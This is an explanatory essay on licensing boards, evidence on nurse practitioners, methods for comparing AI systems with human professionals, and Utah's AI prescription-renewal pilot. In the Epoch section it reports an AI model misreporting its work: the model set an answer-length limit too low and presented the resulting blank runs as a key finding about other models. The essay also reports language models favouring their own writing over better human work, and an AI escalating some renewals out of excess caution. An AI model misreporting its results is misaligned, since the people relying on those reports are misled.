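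But the ruling left professions in control of their boards, and it doesn't require anyone to show that a restriction improves results. A legislature could openly reserve teeth whitening for dentists without any evidence about safety, and competition law would not prevent it.

### How boards discipline

Kennedy's opinion cited an article by Allensworth and the economist Aaron Edlin that compared licensing boards to cartels. Allensworth then spent several years attending board meetings, mostly in Tennessee, for her book *The Licensing Racket* (2025). She found that boards vigorously pursued people who worked without a license, even when nobody had been hurt, but were lenient with license holders who had done serious harm. Doctors who had prescribed opioids recklessly or abused patients often kept their licenses or got them back after a course or a period of probation.

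She attributes this more to sympathy than to greed. Board members are mostly part-time volunteers who can imagine being the accused colleague, know how many years of training a revocation would waste, and believe in second chances. They also have few investigators. She studied a small number of boards closely, and her evidence can't show how often leniency turned out well, but a larger dataset is consistent with her account. In 2011, Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants stricter discipline, examined 10,672 doctors whose hospitals had restricted or withdrawn their right to treat patients there. State boards had taken no action against 55 percent of them. Some of those doctors may not have deserved board discipline, but a hospital that bars one of its own doctors has usually seen more of that doctor's work than a board will.

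### Nurse practitioners and the choice of evidence

Nurse practitioners are nurses with graduate training who diagnose illnesses and prescribe drugs. According to Smith (2026), in *AMA*, more than half of American states let them practice without a doctor's supervision. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' organization in the country, opposes this. Both professions now cite patients' results to support their positions, but neither uses those results to decide which of its own members may practice.

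The nurses' best-known evidence is a randomized trial that Mary Mundinger, then dean of Columbia University's nursing school, and colleagues published in 2000. They took 1,316 patients who had come to an emergency room or urgent care center in New York and needed a regular source of care, and assigned each to a clinic staffed by either doctors or nurse practitioners. The nurses had the same authority as the doctors, including to prescribe. After six months the two groups were alike in health, use of services, and test results for asthma and diabetes. The nurses' patients with high blood pressure had slightly lower diastolic readings. Two years later there was still no significant difference in health. Mundinger told Medical Economics that outcomes were "indistinguishable", which suggested that nurse practitioners and doctors were interchangeable in this work.

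California Healthline's *JAMA* reported at the time that the AMA objected to the patients as a "narrow population", mostly healthy, middle-aged Hispanic women on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Harold Sox, a doctor who wrote an editorial alongside the trial, called the evidence of interchangeability "far from convincing", according to FPM's *Monitor* (2000). The trial's size was also a problem, because a small trial can miss a real difference. Suppose that 5 percent of doctors' patients and 6 percent of nurses' patients end up in the hospital unnecessarily. A trial of 1,316 patients, split evenly, would have only about a one in eight chance of detecting that difference. Detecting it reliably would take around 16,000 patients.

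The doctors' best evidence comes from a much larger study, *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022), which used 1.1 million visits to emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The VA began letting nurse practitioners work unsupervised in December 2016. The sample had 44 departments, 156 nurse practitioners and 1,348 doctors, according to *Productivity varies between physicians and NPs, economists suggest* in Becker's Hospital Review.

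Because these patients weren't randomly assigned, Chan and Chen used the staff schedule. They compared patients who came to the same department at the same hour, on the same day of the week and in the same month. Patients who came when more nurse practitioners were on duty were more likely to see one, for reasons unrelated to their illness. On average, seeing a nurse practitioner lengthened a visit by 11 percent and raised its cost by 7 percent. Preventable hospital stays in the next 30 days, a standard measure of quality, rose by 20 percent. Deaths within 30 days didn't differ significantly.

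A simple comparison of the two groups' patients gives the opposite result. Nurse practitioners appear to use fewer resources and have fewer patients return to the hospital, but only because departments gave them healthier patients. The same bias could affect many of the favorable studies that nurses cite, because they compare patients who weren't randomly assigned.

The two studies reached different results partly because they measured different things in different places. Mundinger's team followed people in routine care, where a clinician has time to adjust a treatment, and looked at satisfaction, general health and blood tests. Chan and Chen studied urgent decisions, where missing something can put a patient back in the hospital within weeks, and had enough cases to detect a modest gap. They found a smaller gap for simpler cases. Both results can be right, and which one applies depends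 on the job. Chan told the AMA that the findings may not carry over to primary care (Smith, *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED*). Other research on veterans found that nurse practitioners and physician assistants may do no worse than doctors in primary care, although they worked under doctors' supervision for most of the period studied.

Each side cites the evidence that suits it. The American Association of Nurse Practitioners' *Literature on Quality of Nurse Practitioner Practice*, updated in January 2026, lists dozens of studies and says research has "consistently demonstrated" excellent results. The list includes Mundinger's trial and several reviews of emergency care, but not Chan and Chen's study, which had been available for more than three years. It does include another paper Chan co-wrote, which found that nurse practitioners and doctors prescribed unsuitable drugs to older patients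 at the same rate.

The AMA had dismissed Mundinger's patients as too narrow a group, but it has promoted a study of veterans in emergency rooms without raising the same objection. In *Nurse practitioners’ care linked to 11% longer stays in the ED*, an article on the AMA's website, O'Reilly gives the study's figures for cost and preventable hospital stays but not its finding on deaths. O'Reilly also reports that the AMA worked with more than 40 medical associations in 2026 to defeat bills that would widen other occupations' scope of practice.

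The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that sides with the nurses, has also criticized the study. It points out that most nurse practitioners in emergency care trained in family medicine, and that the veterans' system doesn't require a certificate in emergency care. This may explain part of the gap, which also narrowed as nurses gained experience. But it is an argument for a tougher input standard, which is at odds with Cato's support for looser licensing.

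In June 2026 the AMA's delegates voted to fund independent studies comparing patients' results under unsupervised nurse practitioners and under teams led by doctors. The studies could produce results the AMA won't like, but they would cover only differences between the professions, and Chan and Chen found larger differences within each. A randomly chosen nurse practitioner would be more productive than a randomly chosen doctor 38 percent of the time. Replacing a doctor at the 25th percentile with one at the 75th would save about $900,000 a year in medical spending, roughly three times the average gap between a nurse practitioner and a doctor. Pay within each profession bore little relation to these differences. A hospital trying to improve its emergency department's results would therefore gain more from knowing how each clinician's patients fared than from knowing which license the clinician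 held.

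## What AI systems are compared with: expert agreement, expert preference or results

A hospital deciding whether to use an AI system for a task wants to know whether patients would do better with it than with the hospital's own doctors. To find out, it needs a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same task, but usually nobody has one. New York's death rates provide one for bypass surgery, but most family doctors, lawyers and accountants have no comparable record.

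Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes a sensible proposal by Eric Bressman and colleagues to license clinical AI systems much as states license doctors. An AI would pass board-style exams, work under supervision at selected hospitals, retake updated tests every year and report measures of its clinical performance. State boards don't generally collect such measures for doctors, so the AI's regulator would have little to compare the reports with.

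A randomized trial can provide the missing baseline by measuring results with and without the AI. Trials are slow and expensive, so testers more often check whether the AI makes the same decisions as professionals, or whether professionals like its work. Both alternatives use professional opinion as the reference standard, meaning the answer counted as correct.

### Agreement with professionals

To measure agreement, a tester gives the AI cases that professionals have already decided and calculates the concordance, the share of cases in which the AI's decision matches theirs. Utah uses concordance to judge an AI system that renews prescriptions. The method is cheap because the records already exist and nobody has to wait to see what happens to the patients.

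Concordance doesn't show who was right when an AI and the experts disagree, or whether both were wrong when they agree. Suppose physicians make a yes-or-no decision correctly 85 percent of the time, an AI does so 95 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 80.75 percent of cases (0.85 × 0.95) and both are wrong in 0.75 percent (0.15 × 0.05), so they agree in only 81.5 percent. An AI that copied the physicians, including their errors, would agree with them in every case.

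| AI system | Right decisions | Agreement with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the physicians | 85% | 100% |
| Errs only in cases where the physicians also err | 95% | 90% |
| Never errs | 100% | 85% |
| Errs independently of the physicians | 95% | 81.5% |
| Errs independently of the physicians | 85% | 74.5% |

In the 81.5 percent example, the AI is right in about three-quarters of the disagreements, but every disagreement lowers its score. When systems' errors are independent of the physicians' errors, a more accurate system scores higher. Real errors are rarely independent, though, because some cases are hard for everyone and an AI trained on physicians' records may learn their habits. Two systems that are both right 95 percent of the time could score from 80 to 90 percent, depending on how much their mistakes overlap with the physicians'.

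A pass mark for agreement makes this worse. If a regulator required 95 percent agreement with these physicians, it would reject every AI that is right more than 90 percent of the time, because any such system must disagree with them in more than 5 percent of cases.

High agreement can also be weak evidence of skill. If physicians approve 95 of every 100 renewal requests, a program that approved every request without reading it would agree with them 95 percent of the time. Statisticians therefore often report kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

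Concordance is still useful for identifying an AI that often departs from ordinary practice and so needs checking before it treats anyone. Where ordinary practice is known to be good, copying it is also a reasonable goal. A tester can learn more by sending the disagreements to independent reviewers who don't know which decision was the AI's. In the example, the reviewers would see 18.5 percent of the cases and could discover that the AI was usually right. They would never see the cases in which the AI and the physicians made the same mistake, which include every mistake made by an AI that only copies physicians.

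### Professionals' ratings and preferences

A tester can also show professionals the AI's work and ask how good it is, instead of comparing decisions. One way to do this is to have them write a rubric in advance, a list of what a good answer should contain or avoid. HealthBench, a test from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses this method. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it consists of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written rubrics, and 262 physicians who together covered 60 countries helped develop it. The score measures how well the answers met the physicians' criteria.

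Leading models roughly doubled their average HealthBench score within a year, but their worst-case scores were about a third lower than their averages. They were still unreliable at handling emergencies and at asking for information the user had left out. An average can hide this kind of failure. If a model gives correct advice about chest pain 95 percent of the time and ten people ask it, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one gets bad advice.

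A response also earns no credit for strengths the rubric's writers didn't think of, and the rubric can't show whether a patient would follow the advice or get better. A HealthBench score alone doesn't show how a practicing doctor would do on the same conversations.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, compares AI work with human work. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. One accounting task concerns the profits and losses of a music tour. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by the AI and a human expert and said which was better. The headline score is the share of comparisons that the AI won or tied. An AI can therefore be judged better than an expert, which can't happen on a test of agreement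 with experts.

The best model in the autumn of 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 percent of the time. OpenAI reported that its own models improved from 12.5 percent for GPT-4o to 39 percent for GPT-5. These models are now several generations old. Because ties count as successes, a model that matched the experts would score above 50 percent. If graders called a tie in one comparison out of ten, for example, it would score 55 percent.

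The graders agreed with one another only 71 percent of the time. If every comparison had a right answer and only two possible verdicts, each grader would have been right about 82 percent of the time. Such errors pull scores toward 50 percent, so an AI whose work was really better on 20 percent of the tasks would score about 31 percent, and one whose work was really better on 90 percent would score about 76 percent. Noise similarly makes the best and worst surgeons harder to tell from the rest.

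The graders were also rating presentation. Claude did especially well on the appearance of its documents and slides, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy and lost mainly because of formatting. After the researchers told GPT-5 to check its layouts and made a few other changes to how they ran it, its win rate rose by five percentage points, although the model was no more knowledgeable. Appearance matters to a client, but a grader who is short of time may give it too much weight.

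A losing entry could also be anything from slightly worse to dangerous, so Patwardhan and colleagues asked another set of experts to review the tasks that GPT-5 had lost. These experts most often rated its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29 percent of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3 percent that were "catastrophic", a category for failures such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In 23 percent, they thought the AI's work was better than the human's.

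### When AI systems do the grading

Expert grading took more than an hour per comparison, and each model needed nine comparisons per task, so scoring one model took about 2,000 hours of experts' time. OpenAI also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66 percent of the time, but OpenAI doesn't consider it a full substitute and recommends human grading.

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value AI systems produce for the energy they use, scored GDPval tasks with Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the judge instead of human experts. As a check, the researchers compared Gemini's verdicts with those of two other models and found that pairs of judges agreed 72 to 77 percent of the time, slightly more often than OpenAI's experts had. Agreement between AI judges has the same weakness as agreement between experts, since models trained on similar text may share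 tastes and blind spots. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 that language models recognize and favor their own writing.

### An employer's standard

GDPval measures whether an AI's work is better than a person's, but an employer wants to know whether it is good enough to use. In early 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested this by giving AI agents three tasks that people had done at Epoch. The agents failed all of them. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* argues that this kind of test is an underrated way to track what AI could do to real jobs.

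By October the group had a larger version, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The graders used the criteria they would apply to an employee, and a score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. They stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch would reject or send back all of that work if an employee had submitted it.

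Some of the failures were errors of judgment that a simpler test would miss. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these blanks as a key finding about the models' abilities.

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

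Epoch's results look much worse than GDPval's, although the models are far more capable, partly because the tasks differ. GDPval's prompts contain everything the worker needs, while Epoch's tasks require the AI to find out for itself what matters. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's prompts to 42 percent of their length, leaving out details such as where in the files to find the data, GPT-5 did worse.

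The Epoch figures are also biased toward pessimism about AI. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and it now partly automates that work. A test that removes the tasks AI has mastered will keep showing that AI can't do the ones that are left. The test also needs a human score for comparison, because employees' first drafts often need revision too, and an average employee might not score 100 percent on the same criteria. The graders all came from one small organization, which has its own house style and an interest in whether AI can replace its staff.

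### Counting the cancers that screening missed

Radiologists can disagree about a breast scan, but a cancer that they miss usually shows up later. Sweden normally offers women a scan every 18 months to two years and has two radiologists read each one. An interval cancer is one that screening didn't detect and that appears before the next round, or within two years of the last scheduled scan. Some of these tumors grew after the scan, and others were already there.

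The MASAI trial, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), used interval cancers to compare ordinary screening with AI-supported screening. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to the usual two readers between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, the software assigned each scan to one radiologist or two and helped the radiologists look for cancers.

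HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports the trial's main result, 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 women and 93. The trial aimed to show that AI-supported screening was no worse than double reading by more than a preset margin, and it did. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* goes further and says that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12 percent, which is the same gap expressed as a proportion. With so few cases, the true effect could plausibly be anything from about a third fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more.

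Other results from the trial were clearer. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) cites earlier reports from the trial that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44 percent and raised the number of cancers detected by 29 percent. Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of the cancers that came to light during the trial, and epocrates gives 73.8 percent for screening without it. Screening correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women in both groups.

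These figures imply that the radiologists found about 262 cancers at screening without AI and about 338 with it. The AI group had about 76 more cancers found early but only 11 fewer that appeared later, so most of the extra cancers were evidently not about to cause symptoms. Finding them sooner may have spared some women harsher treatment or saved their lives, but other women may have been treated unnecessarily for tumors that grew too slowly to ever cause harm. The next rounds of screening should help to show how common each outcome was, because if AI was finding dangerous cancers early, fewer should turn up in the AI group then.

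The control group in the MASAI trial supplied the human baseline, so the researchers didn't need public records of Swedish radiologists' mistakes. A profession that hasn't measured its results can't prevent outcome testing, but it does make the testing slower and more expensive. The trial enrolled more than 100,000 women and took nearly five years from the first scan to the published result. The Swedish government and cancer charities helped pay for it.

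### The same tool judged by doctors and by patients' results

Only a few trials have measured what happens to patients when clinicians use a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The most informative evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, because researchers have tested the same tool against both expert judgment and patient results. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised year of practice. The tool, AI Consult, reads an officer's notes in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must view a red warning but can ignore its advice.

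*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits in early 2025 to clinicians with and without the tool, which Penda had randomly given to half of the clinicians at each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model ran the tool, paid for the study, chose the physicians and took part in the analysis.

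When two of the physicians rated the same visit, they often disagreed about whether an error had occurred (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). For treatment errors, this works out to agreement in roughly 61 percent of visits, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. If the disagreement was random, it would have reduced the measured difference between the groups, so the tool's real effect on the quality of care could be larger than the study found.

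A different problem could have exaggerated the effect. The physicians saw only the notes, and officers with the tool wrote longer ones, about 600 characters against 490 by the end of the study. Officers who asked the same questions but wrote down more of the answers would have appeared to make fewer errors. There is a hint of this in the results when two OpenAI models rated the notes instead of physicians. Their ratings showed treatment errors falling by 19 and 21.5 percent. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less meaningful when people aim for it. The officers had revised their notes to satisfy one OpenAI model, and other OpenAI models then graded them. Visits with AI also took longer, a median of about 16 minutes instead of 13, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra time.

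Penda also telephoned patients eight days after their visits. Among those it reached, 3.8 percent of the AI group and 4.3 percent of the non-AI group were not feeling better. Chance could explain the difference, and about 60 percent of patients had no follow-up data.

A later, stricter trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Nature Medicine, 2026), enrolled 9,691 Penda patients between April and July 2025 and randomized 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. The University of Birmingham says its experts ran the trial (*AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*). A panel of experts determined the main outcome, which was treatment failure within 14 days. ReachMD reports that treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients with AI and 2.0 percent without, a difference that was not statistically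 significant. As before, reviewers who didn't know which officers had used the tool preferred the AI group's notes, diagnoses and treatment plans.

| What the researchers measured | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with a diagnostic error, as rated by physicians (2025 study) | about 35% | about 29% |
| Visits with a treatment error, as rated by physicians (2025 study) | about 57% | about 50% |
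| Patients not feeling better after eight days (2025 study) | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Patients whose treatment failed within 14 days (2026 trial) | 2.0% | 2.2% |

Treatment failures were too rare for the trial to establish that the tool improved the paperwork but not the patients' health. If AI had cut failures by 16 percent, the proportion by which physicians thought it had cut diagnostic errors, a trial this size would have had only about a one in five chance of detecting the reduction. The results are compatible with anything from about a sixth fewer failures to 45 percent more.

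The table also shows that the physicians' ratings had little to do with short-term recovery. The physicians found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without AI, yet only about one in 23 of the patients Penda reached was not feeling better a week later. Most people who go to a clinic with a cough or a fever recover whatever the clinician does. Many of the errors must have done no visible harm within two weeks, and some may have been matters of opinion.

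Still, a tool could matter a lot to a few people without changing the average. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Penda clinician named Njeri says she would have sent one child home if the AI had not warned her. She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. A handful of such cases among nearly 10,000 patients would barely change the rate of treatment failure. Newer models had also long surpassed the one tested in the trial, GPT-4o, by the time the results came out.

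Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) avoided relying on notes in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, a study at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a plan for each patient, received feedback from a language model and could then revise the plan. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the same patient, and assessed the plans without knowing which had followed AI feedback. Laboratory tests for common conditions provided a check that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. Other physicians later reviewed some of the notes, so their verdicts can be compared with that of the physician who examined the patient.

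### When expert judgment is the better test

Penda's results also show why patients' outcomes can't fully replace expert judgment. Patients who received drugs the physicians judged inappropriate were less likely to seek more care elsewhere (7.9 percent) than those who received only appropriate drugs (12.3 percent). A patient who wants an antibiotic for a cold may be pleased to get it. If the clinics judged a tool by how many patients came back or went elsewhere, they would penalize it for discouraging needless prescriptions. The main harm from those prescriptions is antibiotic resistance, which affects other people years later and won't appear in a 14-day follow-up.

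In other work the result may come too late or too rarely to be useful. A badly drafted will may cause no trouble until its author dies, and a careless audit may never matter if the company stays solvent. When a client wins a lawsuit, the reason may be the lawyer, the judge or the facts. An expert can find the mistake in the will while its author is still alive. Experts can also spot danger before anyone gets hurt, whereas a trial that measured the harm would have to let it happen. GPT-5 lost about six in ten of its GDPval comparisons, and if 3 percent of those losses were catastrophic, about 2 percent of all its work would have been dangerous to use.

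The case for expert judgment is weaker when the experts disagree as often as Penda's physicians did, or when they may have a stake in the answer. Lawyers may prefer a memo laid out the way their own firm does it. They may also mark down an AI's work because they see it as a rival, which is why careful tests hide who produced what. That is hard to do, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that graders may have recognized the AI entries, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person and xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Nobody can tell from the results whether this helped or hurt the models. A tester could find out by labeling some AI work as human and some human work as AI, then measuring how much the verdicts change.

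Testers can also check experts' ratings against results where they have both. If the visits that physicians rated worst led to more treatment failures, the ratings would be a reasonable substitute where outcomes are slow or rare. Penda's first study had ratings for 5,666 visits and follow-up calls for somewhat under 40 percent of its patients. That leaves about 2,200 visits with both, and probably fewer than 100 patients who weren't feeling better, which is too few to tell whether low ratings predict treatment failure.

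## Utah's AI prescription pilot: a dispute over who may judge the system

In January 2026 Utah announced that an AI system could renew prescriptions for state residents. A company called Doctronic would run the system, and its own doctors would check the system's decisions. State officials called it the first state-approved program of its kind, according to GovTech. By April most members of Utah's medical licensing board wanted it suspended. Much of the dispute since then has been about who should judge the system's safety and what they should measure.

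### What the state agreed to

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and put it in charge of a regulatory sandbox, which waives certain rules for a limited time so that a company can test a product in real use. The agency that enforces a rule must also sign any waiver of it, and for medicine that is the Division of Professional Licensing. *Frequently Asked Questions*, published by the office, lists the office's aims as learning how people use AI, protecting the public and fostering innovation, so the office that supervises a pilot also has the job of encouraging new products.

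Doctronic has run a free health chatbot since 2023 and sells video visits with doctors for $39. In October 2025 it signed a 12-month agreement with Utah. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all parties signed despite its title. The licensing division promised not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice, and not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI had decided. Patients kept their right to sue.

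To get a renewal, a patient creates an account, proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network with records of what pharmacies have dispensed. The patient then answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and whether the drug is working, and the system decides whether to renew for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't prescribe a new drug or change a dose.

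The original list had about 190 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, depression and asthma, but no controlled substances or injections. The system must pass a case to a doctor if it is too complex, if the patient may be having a complication from the drug or if the information conflicts, such as when Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal back to one.

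Doctors' supervision of the AI loosens over three phases. In phase one, a Utah-licensed doctor reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In phase two, the AI sends renewals directly and a doctor reviews every one afterward. In phase three, doctors review a monthly sample of 5 to 10 percent. The signed agreement set phase one at 250 patients and phase two at the next 1,000. The state later changed the first threshold. Each group of medications now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own, and the office must approve the move to phase two.

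### What Doctronic has to measure

The agreement requires Doctronic to report how many requests the AI approves, how often doctors agree with it and how many prescriptions reach the pharmacy. In phase two the company also reports how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, and in phase three it also reports customer satisfaction and speed. The agreement sets no pass mark for any of these measures.

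None of these is an outcome measure, and agreement with doctors shows only that the AI makes the same decisions they do. A low escalation rate could mean that the system handles cases well or that it misses warning signs. Doctronic must report any harm from a renewal that it learns about, but apart from a satisfaction survey, the pilot agreement doesn't require it to contact patients to check on them, the way Penda's clinics in Nairobi did.

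In January the state said it would also track whether patients kept taking their medicines, as well as safety and costs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy later agreed with Doctronic to collect the main safety figures first and leave most outcomes for later phases, according to the office's page of updates on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. That order is defensible, because a renewed blood pressure pill prevents strokes over years and a few months of data would not show the benefit. But patients who choose an AI service may be healthier or sicker than others, and the agreement provides no comparison group, so even good outcome data would be hard to interpret.

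### What 250 clean cases can establish

Suppose doctors check 250 renewals and find no serious error. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a rare error may not have come up yet. If the true rate is p, the chance of 250 clean cases in a row is

(1 − p)²⁵⁰

This falls to 5 percent when p is about 1.2 percent, so we can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no higher than that. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper limit at about 3 / n after n cases with no errors.

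At a rate of 1.2 percent, 10,000 renewals would include 120 serious errors. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a serious error, and ruling out one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. The original phases one and two, with 1,250 patients in total and one renewal each, could have ruled out a rate above 0.24 percent, or about one in 400, if no serious errors had occurred.

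The change to 250 prescriptions per group was an improvement. Spread over 190 drugs, the original 250 patients would have provided one or two cases for the average drug and none for many, so a dangerous drug could have reached phase two without being tested. If there were eight groups, phase one would cover 2,000 prescriptions, and a clean record would put the limit for the whole program at 0.15 percent, though the limit for each group would still be 1.2 percent.

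These limits also assume that the reviewing doctor notices every serious error. The doctor works from the information that the AI collected, so if the AI's questions didn't bring out that a patient had been fainting, the doctor would probably approve the renewal too. In phase three, a sample of 5 to 10 percent would include only about that share of the errors.

### Where the 99 percent came from

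Doctronic supported its application with a study in which its AI's treatment plans matched those of doctors in 99.2 percent of cases. Two of the company's founders, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, co-wrote it. The study covered 500 urgent-care video visits and no renewals, so it is weak evidence of whether the AI can tell when a patient should stop taking a drug.

In the same study, the AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's only 81 percent of the time. Agreement on treatment can be higher than agreement on diagnosis because several minor illnesses call for the same treatment, but this makes agreement on treatment an easy test. Experts reviewed the cases where the diagnoses differed and preferred the AI's in 36.1 percent of them.

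### The board's letter and the state's reply

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the medical board's 14 members, eight doctors and three physician assistants, wrote to the AI office. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) said it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and strongly recommended suspending it "pending further discussion". It argued that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that people who keep refilling without that review may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years. It also accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override patient safety.

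The heads of the office and the licensing division refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic* (2026). They wrote that practicing clinicians had reviewed the plan before launch, that the state had no financial interest in the outcome, and that the pilot was safe because a doctor was still approving every renewal. They reminded the members that the board was advisory and state law expected it to act in public meetings rather than by private letter. They also offered the board the data on agreement and escalation, and a chance to comment on future proposals.

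Utah's medical board could only make a request, whereas North Carolina's dental board had frightened teeth whiteners out of business by sending letters on its own authority. This limit protects Doctronic from competitors who control a licensing board, but it also let the state launch a medical service without consulting its own appointed medical advisers.

The state had good reason to reject the demand for immediate suspension, since stopping the pilot in phase one would have protected few people. Its case against the objection that renewal without a doctor is unsafe was weaker, because the later phases remove the doctor's approval. In June the American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents internal medicine specialists, made this point in a letter to the board's chair and added that agreement rates alone don't show that the tool is safe to use independently.

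### Two ways to judge a renewal

The best support for the board's clinical argument comes from the state. On May 6 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient collected, but it doesn't reliably show that her kidneys are failing, that she is pregnant or that a specialist told her last month to stop taking the drug. The office conceded that missing information matters most in treating long-term illness, which is what the pilot does.

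The board could also point out that nearly all the evidence came from Doctronic. Companies that apply to the sandbox supply the evidence that their products work, and Doctronic employs or contracts the doctors who judge its AI.

The state's best argument is that the board compared the AI with careful doctors instead of ordinary practice. The office described clinics where a doctor covering for a colleague works through a queue of refill requests with little review of each patient. Telehealth companies renew prescriptions for strangers. Pharmacists in most states can provide an emergency refill when they can't reach the prescriber, and in Utah it can be a 30-day supply. By one estimate, 22 percent of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider. If Doctronic turned those patients away for lack of a record, some would go without their medicine.

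Parts of this argument are weaker than they look. An emergency refill is a stopgap, and the pharmacist usually meets the patient, whereas Doctronic can renew a prescription for 90 days. The office also cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year. Pavelle attributes about 30 percent of that failure to difficulty getting prescriptions filled, a figure that includes people who can't afford the drug. Utah has about 1 percent of the country's population, so its share of the deaths linked to that difficulty would be under 400 a year, and quicker renewals could prevent only some of them.

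Neither side has shown how often ordinary renewals go wrong. The board's letter gives no error rate for doctors, and the office acknowledged that national data on how closely doctors review each renewal are limited. An AI that approves unsafe renewals 1 percent of the time would be a large improvement if doctors do so 3 percent of the time, but dangerous if their rate is 0.1 percent. Independent clinicians could begin to find out by reviewing a few thousand ordinary renewals from Utah clinics mixed with Doctronic's, without knowing which were which.

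The board did not ask for any such audit of its own profession. But some of its members, and members of the pharmacy board, made specific objections to drugs on the list, and the state acted on them. It removed flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms. It also removed butalbital, a habit-forming barbiturate in some headache pills, because the list was meant for drugs with low abuse potential. For blood thinners, the office proposed questions about bleeding before each refill, a visit to a doctor at about 90 days and current laboratory results. These changes suggest that the state's first review missed things, since in the same memo the state described the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory tests.

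The office decided not to require medical records. Instead, Doctronic would have to encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit with a doctor, and note why any patient declined both.

### The first results

In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and sent 28 percent to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving the rest. Of the cases the AI sent to a doctor, they thought 69 percent were sent appropriately and 31 percent were sent out of too much caution.

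Based on these figures, the doctors agreed with the AI in about 85 percent of all cases. They would have been willing to renew in about 74 percent, so a program that approved every request would have matched them that often. The AI did better than that, but by much less than the 91 percent figure suggests.

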